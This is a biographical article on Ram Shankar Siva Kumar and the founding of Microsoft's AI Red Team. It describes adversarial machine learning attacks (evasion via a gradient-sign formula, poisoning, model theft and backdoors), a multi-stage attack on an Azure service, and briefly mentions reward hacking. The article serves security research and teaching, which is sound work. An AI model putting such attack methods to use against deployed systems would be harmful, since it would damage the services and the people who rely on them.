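# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar: a professional biography of the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team

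## From Carnegie Mellon to security data science at Microsoft, to 2018

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is a Microsoft researcher who works on both machine learning and computer security, where the two fields overlap. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is an affiliate, he founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems in order to defend them. In his first years at Microsoft, he helped build machine learning systems that searched the company's cloud for intruders, and he then turned to the weaknesses of such systems. His career illustrates fairly well how AI security became a job of its own. Most public information about his early career comes from notes that he or his employer gave to conference organisers, and these notes do not always agree.

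He holds two master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon University. An undated speaker note from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists them as Electrical and Computer Engineering, and Engineering and Technology Innovation Management. An earlier note, *Ram Shankar, Microsoft* (2015), lists computer science in place of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The latter is probably right, since O'Reilly's March 2018 conference note, *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, also lists it.

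The date of his move to Microsoft is also slightly uncertain. He said in a Microsoft podcast, *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), that he joined in 2013. The business directory The Org, a weaker source, gives August 2012. A Bloomberg profile from January 2019, which Fortune carried as *Microsoft, Google Use Artificial Intelligence to Fight Hackers* (2019), put his arrival from Carnegie Mellon "six years ago", which fits either date. Bloomberg reported that he had agreed to a second-round interview because his sister liked a television drama set in Seattle.

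### Finding intruders in logs

He joined the field of security data science, which looks for attacks in the records that logins, program launches and permission changes leave on a large network. Software learns from those records what is normal for an account or machine and flags departures from it. The advantage over hand-written rules is that nobody has to foresee the particular attack. However, unusual events happen constantly on a large network, and hardly any of them are break-ins.

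*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) described this trouble from inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure then depended on more than 300 backend services and handled 450 billion login events a year. One detector looked for programs with names that imitated common Windows ones, because attackers would call a tool "ccalc.exe" to pass it off as the calculator, "calc.exe". It flagged "psping.exe", a popular utility that Microsoft's own engineers were using, as an imitation of "ping.exe". Another detector treated a login at midnight on a weekend as suspicious. But the timestamps were all in Greenwich time, privacy rules prevented the use of IP addresses that would have revealed the local hour, and the weekend in the Middle East differs from the weekend in America.

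The three engineers concluded that a better algorithm would not solve this problem. They distinguished statistically odd events from "security interesting" ones, which match the way an attacker works and differ from expected activity. To find the security interesting events, they combined machine learning with rules written by security analysts. The rules could filter the model's alerts or go into the model as yes-or-no inputs. They also considered combining rules and probabilities in a single model, but found that this took too long to compute at cloud scale.

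The login detector is the best-known case. Bloomberg's profile opened with an administrator at a large retailer who usually logged in from New York but in 2018 seemed to be trying to log in from Romania. The attempt came from a hacker, and Microsoft alerted the customer before the intruder got far. At the time, Siva Kumar managed about 18 engineers who developed such algorithms and made them fast enough to use. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that a system for detecting fake logins had once wrongly flagged 2.8% of legitimate logins as attacks. Microsoft had since reduced this false positive rate to 0.001%.

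For every billion legitimate logins, a false alarm rate of 2.8% produces 28 million false alarms, and a rate of 0.001% produces 10,000. Even at the lower rate, the 450 billion logins a year reported in the 2017 paper would produce about 12,000 false alarms a day. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts the user for a second proof of identity, as the paper proposed for unusual locations, but unworkable if an analyst has to read each one.

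The starting figure is in doubt. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave the first version's rate as 28%, ten times Bloomberg's number, and equated it to 280 million "suspicious" logins. Slides from one of his talks, *Advances in Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, also give 28%. Bloomberg's 2.8% could be a slipped decimal point or could refer to a different version of the system. The accounts also differ on what lowered the rate. The paper credits rules added to the model so that it could recognise company proxies, mobile phone networks and probable holidays. The slides suggest almost the opposite, comparing "rules only" at 28% with "machine learning" at .001%. Bloomberg attributed the improvement to learning from each customer's own data. The paper's account is the most specific and deserves the most weight. Neither the paper nor Bloomberg gave the share of real break-ins that the system caught,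 and a filter that removes false alarms can also remove true ones.

The system was not Siva Kumar's alone. In *Security Data Science at Cloud Scale*, his colleague Roy (2018) presented the same login problem and a solution that used random walks and Markov chains, which model chance movement from one state to the next. The slides from Siva Kumar's talk show that each user had a "reachability" score for each place and network. One user scored 978 for Microsoft's network in Redmond and 152 for Verizon in Boston. A higher score presumably meant that a login from there was less surprising. The system retrained on 783 gigabytes of data a day and evaluated each login within milliseconds.

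### The lateral movement patent

An intruder who is already inside a network and has a real employee's password is harder to detect than one trying to log in from Romania. *Lateral Movement Detection* (Siva Kumar, Vu and colleagues, 2016), a patent application that Microsoft filed in September 2014, addressed this harder case. Lateral movement is when an intruder moves from one machine to another. For example, after someone clicks a malicious link, the attacker takes over that computer, steals the credentials stored on it, and uses them to enter neighbouring computers and search for better credentials. The attacker's goal is a domain administrator's account, which gives access to every machine in the domain.

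Each step looks like an authorised account logging on to a machine, so the inventors scored whole logon sessions against past activity. Their design used several separate models built from counts of past events. One assessed the logon itself, given the type of account, the role of the machine and the time. Another assessed the order of security events within the session, which might expose an attacker who imitated an employee's usual hours. A third assessed the time between events, and a fourth detected attempts to log on with explicit credentials, where a user enters a name and password again.

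The system then put the scores on a common scale, weighted them and added them to give each session a single ranking score. Analysts would see a ranked list of alerts and a graph of the attacker's probable path, built from the pairs of accounts and machines that seemed compromised. Their feedback could adjust the weights. The models needed no labelled examples of attacks, which was a practical advantage. In their 2017 paper, Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann noted that a real attack may leave as few as two entries in the relevant log.

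The patent office granted the patent in March 2017, listing eight inventors with Siva Kumar first. In January 2015, the speaker note *Ram Shankar, Microsoft* had credited him with "a slew of patents" in intrusion detection that evaluators had called "fundamental and groundbreaking". Patent Leaderboard's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* lists five issued patents, the earliest from 2017, so the 2015 description must have included applications. The two patents from 2017 share the title "Lateral movement detection" and the same inventors. A patent describes a design but does not show that it performs well. In March 2018, Siva Kumar spoke openly at an O'Reilly conference about detection experiments that had failed, including one on lateral movement in the cloud.

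### The Colloquium and the cowboy

Defenders at other cloud companies had the same difficulties, and Siva Kumar gathered some of them at the Security Data Science Colloquium. The event grew out of long-distance runs with security engineers from Google. In 2016, with his manager's approval, he brought one of them to Microsoft to compare notes with his team, and the first colloquium followed in 2017. In June 2018 the technology news site GeekWire reported from the second, a day-long private meeting he had organised on Microsoft's campus. University researchers attended, along with people from 17 companies, including Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Salesforce.

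Commercial rivals had reason to take part because, as Russinovich told GeekWire, a customer of Google is probably also a customer of Microsoft, so neither company gains when the other's customer is hacked. The organisers still kept GeekWire out of some presentations. The meetings gave Siva Kumar a network outside Microsoft, though it is hard to tell how much they improved anyone's detectors.

GeekWire called him a "security data wrangler", his title in the speaker note of January 2015 and still his title in March 2018. By 3 January 2019, when Bloomberg published its profile, he was a "Data Cowboy", and O'Reilly's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* (2019), a conference note from that March, also gives the new title. Two years later, he said on Microsoft's podcast that the company had no machine learning engineer position when he joined, so his boss told him to pick a title, and he thought of Woody,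 the cowboy in *Toy Story*. The dated notes suggest that his account combines his original choice of title with the later change to "Data Cowboy". But a wrangler also works on a ranch, so he may well have had the cowboy joke in mind from the start.

### When the detector is the target

Siva Kumar was one of the people Microsoft called when the algorithms detected an attack. More than once, it seems, the attacker who woke him was Microsoft's own red team, which attacks the company's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Bloomberg reported that the team bought him cake to make up for the lost sleep.

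The red team also provided data for people building detectors. Siva Kumar and his colleagues considered its exercises the best available approximation of a real attack, but they were expensive, typically took place once every four months, and involved only tens of accounts. Afterwards, someone had to match notes such as "ran tool X" to the right lines in the logs. These exercises tested whether the detector noticed an intruder, but attackers could also target the learned model itself.

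Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when an intruder copies an employee's habits to get past a login detector. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, such as that logins from a certain network are normal. In model theft, the attacker builds a working copy of someone else's model, usually by sending the original many inputs and recording its outputs.

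The standard illustration of evasion is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the image by a simple formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the cost function, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would make the answer worse. The sign function keeps only that direction, as plus or minus, so every value moves by the same small amount, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε at 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet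 labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Their explanation was that neural networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. If a model has n inputs with an average weight of size m, the harmful changes all push the same way and add up to ε × m × n. With the invented but reasonable values ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the total is 7, although each input contributes only 0.00007. Later evidence went against this account, though the attack works whatever the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region of the network, and found them in different regions. The network was also more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

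Defence was only partly successful. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using both clean and altered images, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Calculating the gradient in the formula requires the model's parameters, which an outsider normally lacks. Attackers can get around this through model theft. In Microsoft's podcast, Siva Kumar described how they query a system until they can train a copy, search offline for inputs that fool the copy, and then use those inputs on the original. The copy doesn't have to be exact, because altered images that fool one model often fool others with different designs or training data.

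It was reasonable to ask how much any of this threatened a login detector in 2018, since an intruder can choose the hour and a nearby proxy server but little else, whereas anyone can change every pixel of an image file. Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame, wrote O'Reilly's *4 trends in security data science for 2018*, which noted that both of Siva Kumar's previous annual forecasts had advised readers to invest in adversarial machine learning. But they doubted that 2018 would bring evidence of sophisticated attacks on malware detectors outside the laboratory, because attackers still had easier methods. Siva Kumar's own attention was shifting, however, from detectors that failed by themselves, which he spoke about at the O'Reilly conference in March 2018, to protecting a machine learning system from deliberate manipulation, which he spoke about at the same event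 a year later.

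## Founding the AI Red Team and attacking machine learning, 2018 to 2022

In November 2014 Microsoft described the red team for its cloud services as part of a strategy called "Assume Breach", which assumes that an intruder will get in. However, a machine learning model can fail while the network around it stays secure. For example, someone who poisons the model's training data may not need to break into a server.

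The AI Red Team treated the model itself as a target. Siva Kumar explained why in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, an April 2025 SC Media column. Academic researchers had warned for years that AI systems lacked built-in security, but people in industry dismissed the warnings because they did not think the findings applied to their own products. The team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. It wanted to show that attacks from the research literature were practical and that companies had to invest in defences.

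Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue in terms of risk, which depends on how much damage an attack would do and how likely it is. A model's developers can assess the damage through threat modelling, or working out in advance what could go wrong. An independent red team can then assess the likelihood by trying the attack. This is only partly convincing, because a successful exercise shows that skilled employees can carry out the attack outside a laboratory, but not that any outsider will try.

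According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), the new team at first concentrated on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning systems, the three standard concerns of computer security. Siva Kumar told CSO that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating nation states and other persistent attackers. The two red teams were still separate organisations in June 2026, though they worked together more and more closely.

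Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to "stress test" their systems* (2022) describes the team's work before the generative AI boom. One member might look for flaws in open-source software, while another tested whether an outsider could steal the model or reconstruct its private training data. Engineers then built tools to defend against the common attacks. In February 2022 Amanda Minnich, a member of the team, had to break into a machine learning system run by a Microsoft partner, given only one block of code. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several, and finally gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images in a loop.

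A project typically took between six weeks and three months. A board of executives from across Microsoft governed the team. The company would not tell Tech Brew how it chose projects or what share of its AI systems the team tested.

### The founding date and the claim to be first

Siva Kumar wrote in his 2025 column that he founded the team in 2018. Microsoft gave the same year in an August 2023 post, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* repeated it. CSO put the launch in 2019, and Tech Brew wrote that big technology companies had set up such teams "since 2019".

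All the sources for 2018 go back to Siva Kumar or Microsoft, and he is not always right about dates. In the same column, he dates the panda demonstration to 2016, about two years late. But he and Microsoft are in the best position to know, so 2018 is probably right for the start of the effort. The later date may be when it became a recognisable team.

The name "AI Red Team" may also have come later. In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* named the "Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team" as the group that routinely assessed the security of important machine learning systems. The contact address on the 2020 study begins with "atml", which matches that team's initials. That team was probably the AI Red Team under an earlier name, or at least a closely related group.

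The claim that his team was first is weaker. In the column, Siva Kumar called his group "the industry's first red team focused on AI". But in 2020 he and seven Microsoft colleagues had credited Facebook with starting the first AI red team, and described the practice as unexplored by others. As evidence, they cited a 2019 paper by Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, which was signed "AI Red Team, Facebook AI". The paper presented about 5,000 videos, some with swapped faces, for testing deepfake detectors. It shows that Facebook had a team of that name by October 2019, but not when the team began or whether it attacked Facebook's own models.

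Google's history doesn't settle whether Microsoft's team was the first either. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes a dedicated AI Red Team and a decade of adapting red teaming to new technology, but gives no founding date. In 2022 the Google programme that Tech Brew covered tested for fairness, such as whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones. The three companies used "AI red team" for rather different jobs. Microsoft's team may have been the first to attack its employer's models for security reasons, but the evidence supports only calling it "one of the first".

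### Naming the failures

Siva Kumar needed a common vocabulary to discuss these attacks with developers and lawyers. In 2019 he published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* with David O'Brien, Kendra Albert, Salome Viljoen and Jeffrey Snover, in a collaboration between Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The taxonomy separates intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones.

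Intentional failures include evasion, poisoning and model theft. Unintentional failures include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and distributional shift, where real-world conditions no longer match the training data. If a login detector raises an alarm because it uses the wrong weekend days for the Middle East, the failure is unintentional. If it misses an intruder because the intruder tampered with its training data, the failure is intentional. The two need different remedies because more varied data might fix the first detector, but an attacker can adapt to whatever fixes the second.

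Microsoft used the taxonomy of attacks to organise its developer guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, and to give incident responders a "bug bar" for deciding which attacks to deal with first.

### The interviews at 28 organisations

Siva Kumar and his colleagues then took the list of attacks to 28 organisations and asked how they protected their machine learning systems. At each one they interviewed a developer who built models and a person responsible for security, though in small organisations one person sometimes held both roles. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers chose only organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, but did not explain how they found them.

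Siva Kumar and colleagues reported in their detailed findings that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Another three, all government organisations, gave no satisfactory answer. The headline figure in the introduction, 25 of 28, seems to include those three as a "no", and Microsoft repeated it in October 2020. The proportion is almost the same either way (88% or 89%), but 22 of 25 is the better figure.

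Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst considered such attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Many analysts also assumed that popular machine learning toolkits had already been hardened, or that the cloud provider would handle security.

Each organisation could choose one attack that would hurt it most:

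| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Builds a copy of the model | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Hides a trigger that changes the model's output | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | 2 |

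The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so there is a small error somewhere, but the broad order is probably still right. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016. A financial technology company mentioned Tay by name. Adversarial examples, the type of attack behind the panda picture, came last among the attacks that received any votes. But the ranking measures what organisations feared, and few of them knew enough about these attacks to judge which was most likely.

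The sample had other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. It included no startups, most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe, and about four-fifths were in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. One might expect organisations in such fields to be better prepared than average, which makes the result more worrying. But Microsoft sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in finding a gap.

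Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, took the 28-organisation study as a model but asked different questions. They surveyed 12 professionals online, recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The p-values for the two security measures were 0.017 and 0.035, but the researchers ran six tests, and a standard correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither result meets.

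In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues had Carnegie Mellon students carry out a poisoning attack in a hacking competition and found this a good way to interest them in the subject. Neither study can show whether companies became better protected after 2020, because the researchers did not go back to organisations and ask about their tools. Two studies that Kakkad and colleagues reviewed, with 72 and 21 participants, also found low awareness or little exposure among practitioners, which gives the older finding more support.

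### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

One gap that Siva Kumar and colleagues identified was the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Security analysts already had one for ordinary intrusions, called ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 2013. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. The 2020 study proposed extending ATT&CK to machine learning.

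Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. They kept the ATT&CK layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one, and included only techniques they had judged effective against deployed machine learning systems. Microsoft had learned from its own work that model theft is usually a step towards evasion, and that attackers combine these methods with ordinary ones such as phishing.

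In 2019, two researchers extracted training data from the email security company Proofpoint's filter, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. They used the data to build a system on which an attacker could test emails until some were likely to get past the real filter.

An exercise by the AI Red Team goes further through the stages. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, summarised how the team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. In the terms of the matrix, such an attack runs roughly as follows:

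1. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what the service does and what kind of model it uses.
2. To gain access, the attacker finds a valid account, as the red team did. This is an ordinary technique, and the detectors from Siva Kumar's early career were meant to catch it.
3. The attacker copies useful data out of the network, which is also an ordinary technique.
4. The attacker prepares altered inputs offline, where failed attempts raise no alarm.
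5. The attacker submits the successful inputs to the live service, whose model misjudges them.
6. The impact is the disruption of the service.

An analyst who watches only accounts and networks could miss the last three steps, while a data scientist who watches only the model could miss the two before them. This is the best argument for cataloguing both kinds of technique together. Not every attack needs both. In another exercise, which PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* attributes to the "Azure Red Team", testers used an automated system to keep altering an image to try to make a new Microsoft product misclassify it.

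The urgency of all this is debatable. Microsoft said it had seen a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial machine learning systems over four years, but gave no count. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, was more cautious in an interview MITRE published for the launch. He thought people often overstated the risks of AI. He noted that squirrels are proverbially the power industry's most dangerous adversaries, and that attackers of critical infrastructure don't usually start with AI.

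### Who made the matrix

Siva Kumar's biographies credit him with founding the matrix, but it was a joint product from the start. He was clearly one of its leaders, since MITRE gave his email address and that of its own Mikel Rodriguez as the project's two private contacts. An early contributor list in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* has 40 names, 18 of them from Microsoft, with Siva Kumar's first. MITRE, NVIDIA and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning had four each, and the University of Toronto had three. Bosch, IBM, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had one each. PricewaterhouseCoopers was an official partner, though none of its employees are listed.

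Besides its four names, MITRE brought the ATT&CK model, the trust of security analysts, and an offer to act as a neutral party to which companies could report incidents in confidence. Microsoft could not easily have played that role among its competitors. "Co-founded" would therefore describe Siva Kumar's part better.

Hyrum Anderson was the second name on Microsoft's list. Siva Kumar had written the 2018 forecast with him while Anderson was at Endgame. By 2020 Anderson had moved to Microsoft, and Siva Kumar and colleagues thanked him in their industry study as one of the company's engineers. The two later wrote a book about attacks on machine learning.

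MITRE called the matrix a "first-cut attempt" in the project's repository and asked for corrections. According to Yee Wei Law, more organisations joined, and in 2021 the partners released a second version as MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). ATLAS draws on real incidents, demonstrations by red teams and academic research. By 2023 Google's red team was pointing readers to it, which suggests that it had become a common reference.

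### Counterfit

Microsoft built Counterfit, an open-source tool that automates security tests of AI systems. In a 2023 post, the company said it had created and released the tool in 2020. The release probably came in 2021, since Microsoft's October 2020 announcement doesn't include Counterfit in its list of the company's machine learning security work. MITRE later built Counterfit into its own tools. In 2021, Microsoft also published a framework for assessing the security risks of AI.

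To draw more people into the field, Microsoft also offered $300,000 for academic research on AI security and held a competition in which participants attacked and defended machine learning models. Siva Kumar wrote in his column that the team had decided to open-source everything: its process, its taxonomy of failures and its tools. Open-sourcing made the work easy for other companies to adopt, but much of it suited the models of the time, and the team had to start again when it gained access to GPT-4 in 2022.

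## Legal and policy research and the book with Hyrum Anderson, 2018 to 2024

At Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, Siva Kumar took up questions that his red team could not answer by demonstrating that an attack on a model worked, such as whether the attack was a crime and who should pay for the damage. According to his profile there, he is investigating how to assess the safety of machine learning systems and what AI safety means for policy, politics and law. His Harvard papers mostly address the second question, and he pursued the first mainly at Microsoft.

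He was publishing with the center's researchers by October 2018. In that year's paper, he thanked Azure's security data science team for "holding the fort during his time away", so he had probably taken leave from his job. The conference Black Hat MEA still listed his affiliation with the center for his talk on 3 December 2025.

His other academic posts are harder to date. The Org, an online directory, dates his tech policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley from April 2023 to April 2024, but a later speaker note from NACD, an association of company directors, lists it as current. The directory's end date is probably right, because speakers often reuse old biographies. Both sources also list him on a technical advisory board at the University of Washington, but neither names the department.

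### Legal remedies for an attacked model

Siva Kumar wrote *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) with Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer at Harvard Law School, and David O'Brien and Salomé Viljoen of the Berkman Klein Center. They took attacks from the research literature and asked which American laws would apply to each. They also doubted a claim by the company BigML that intellectual property law would discourage people from stealing models. BigML had made the claim in reply to researchers who showed in 2016 that they could copy models which BigML and other companies rented out online.

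Copyright offers surprisingly little protection. It covers a program's code but not what the program does, so a copy that gives the same answers through different code probably doesn't infringe. It also doesn't cover facts, so an attacker who recovers a table of medical measurements from a model is safer from a copyright claim than one who recovers photographs. Trade secret law might help, but only if the owner has taken reasonable precautions. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only the customer who agreed to it, so if that customer publishes the copied model, the contract gives the owner no rights against anyone who downloads it.

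The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking since 1984, was more promising for owners. In one experiment, researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset so that the doses for a tenth of the patients changed by 359%. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that someone who did this had sent code that damaged the model. Tay was a harder case because Microsoft had designed the chatbot to learn from conversation, and it is unclear when ordinary messages become an attack.

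The four researchers also considered who pays when an attack causes an injury. A drone maker might take a model from a university, convert it with free software and run it on a commercial cloud. If someone fools the model and the drone hits a bystander, a court would have several possible defendants and no industry standard to judge them by. American courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on their products. The researchers expected a European liability framework by mid-2019, but the European Union did not extend its product liability rules to software until 2024.

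They asked machine learning researchers to benchmark attacks and defences, to consider civil liberties, and to build systems with better logs and alerts so that investigators could examine them after an attack. The last request seems to reflect the years Siva Kumar spent looking for intruders in Azure's records.

### Attackers with a good cause

Security engineers normally treat the attacker as the enemy, but Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a face recognition system cannot tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Siva Kumar and Albert wrote the paper with two new co-authors. Jonathon Penney was a legal scholar at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware and other digital threats to activists. Bruce Schneier, of the Harvard Kennedy School, is a well-known writer on security.

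The same attacks that worried companies could be useful to the people whom the models judged:

- Membership inference could tell someone whether a face recognition company had trained on their photograph, which might support a lawsuit.
- Altered images could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing the protesters to automatic identification.
- Model inversion could help outsiders find out whether a lender's secret model used race or gender.

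A defence against any of these attacks would also remove the attack's benefits, and could even lead to more intrusive surveillance. In the paper's hypothetical example, protesters wear masks and the state trains its software to recognise masked faces. The protesters then try clothing and glasses designed to fool the software, and the state switches to scanning irises or recognising people by their walk. Each step is technically plausible, though the four researchers admitted that the sequence might seem far-fetched.

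They took their remedies from efforts to restrain the spyware industry, a subject on which Penney had already published. They wanted vendors to refuse customers with poor human rights records, and to build tools that logged their own use or shut down when misused. They conceded that voluntary measures had not worked well against spyware. The advice about customers is still the paper's most practical, because a company can choose whose systems it defends even though its engineers can't design a defence that stops only bad attackers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised the argument for a wider audience.

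### The legal risk to researchers

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) is about people who test systems without the owner's permission. The same four people wrote it, with Siva Kumar and Penney marked as equal contributors. They examined two parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other prohibits sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer, where "damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

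Federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four read the phrase broadly, so that breaking a website's terms of service could be enough, while three applied it only to users who got around a technical barrier.

Suppose a researcher pays for an image recognition service whose terms, like Google's at the time, prohibit reverse engineering and derivative works. The researcher sends it thousands of pictures and trains a copy on its answers. Others had already copied models from Microsoft, Google and IBM this way, with more than 80% accuracy and for less than $3.

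1. Under the narrow reading, the researcher has probably not broken the access rule. Paying customers may send pictures, and no password or other barrier stood in the way.
2. Under the broad reading, the researcher may have broken it. A court could decide that copying the model was reverse engineering, that the terms prohibited this, and that the access therefore exceeded what the company had authorised.
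3. The damage rule probably doesn't apply under either reading, because the original model still works as before.

The answer therefore depended on geography. Massachusetts was under the broad reading and California under the narrow one, so a test that was probably lawful at Stanford might have been a federal crime at Harvard. The full analysis covered eight attacks, three of which had the same result:

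| Attack | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model stealing, model inversion, membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming a model to do another task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as users download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

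Some of these entries are debatable. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the Act might cover evasion, such as when an altered cheque fooled a bank's image reader, and they counted the bank's lost money as damage. The 2020 analysis followed the statute's definition more closely, but it still treated reprogramming as damage and evasion as causing none, although both rely on unusual inputs and neither changes the model.

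The four researchers favoured the narrow reading. They argued that criminals ignore terms of service, so broad terms mainly deter honest researchers, and that companies unable to rely on such terms would have to build technical protections. The point about deterrence is convincing, but the one about protections is less so, because most of the organisations in Siva Kumar's interview study lacked the tools to protect their models, whatever the law said. It is also uncertain how much broad terms deter researchers. The paper counted more than 2,000 adversarial machine learning studies since 2014 and named no researcher in the field who had been prosecuted.

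### Van Buren and later protections

The four predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in June 2021 it did, by six votes to three. Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database in exchange for money as part of an FBI sting. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. Under the ruling, a user exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to that user.

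The ruling made it very unlikely, anywhere in the country, that the researcher who copied the image model had violated the access rule. However, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. The ruling also didn't concern the damage rule, so poisoning someone else's live model is as risky as before. A company can still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

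In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy helped, but the department can withdraw it, and it does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions. It also may not protect someone who tests a model for bias, since that is not obviously security research. Companies can also give researchers permission to test their systems. In June 2019 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was offering outside hackers rewards and legal guarantees for testing its cloud.

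In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Xiao and Sellars judged that the risks from anti-hacking law, copyright law and terms of service had become better understood and in some respects much smaller, though many remained. Sellars is Albert's law partner, so their assessment is not completely independent.

Siva Kumar continued to work on policy after the three papers. He helped organise a July 2022 workshop that brought together lawyers, companies and security researchers, and wrote its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), with 16 co-authors. According to his Berkman Klein Center profile, his work also appeared in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president.

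### The case for AI insurance

In April 2020, Siva Kumar argued that insurance might compensate a company for an attack when the law can't. He made the argument in Harvard Business Review's *The case for AI insurance* with Frank Nagle, a Harvard Business School professor who studies the economics of technology. They warned that most business leaders did not know their own risk and that existing cyber insurance generally did not fully cover machine learning. According to a summary in Risk Academy's *The Case for AI Insurance*, the possible losses included data breaches, business interruption, property damage and even bodily harm.

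An insurer needs past losses to set a price, and in 2020 there were few. It also needs its customers' losses to be fairly independent, but many customers may rent the same machine learning model, so a single attack could lead to many claims at once.

Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and the American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* discussed other emerging products. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose insurer adopts them may need a separate AI policy, as the 2020 article seems to have anticipated.

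### The book

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (Siva Kumar, Anderson and Schneier, 2023) tells the story of attacks on AI for people outside the field. Siva Kumar, who called the book his "pandemic sourdough", wrote it with Hyrum Anderson, and Schneier wrote the foreword. By the time it was published, Anderson had left Microsoft for the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

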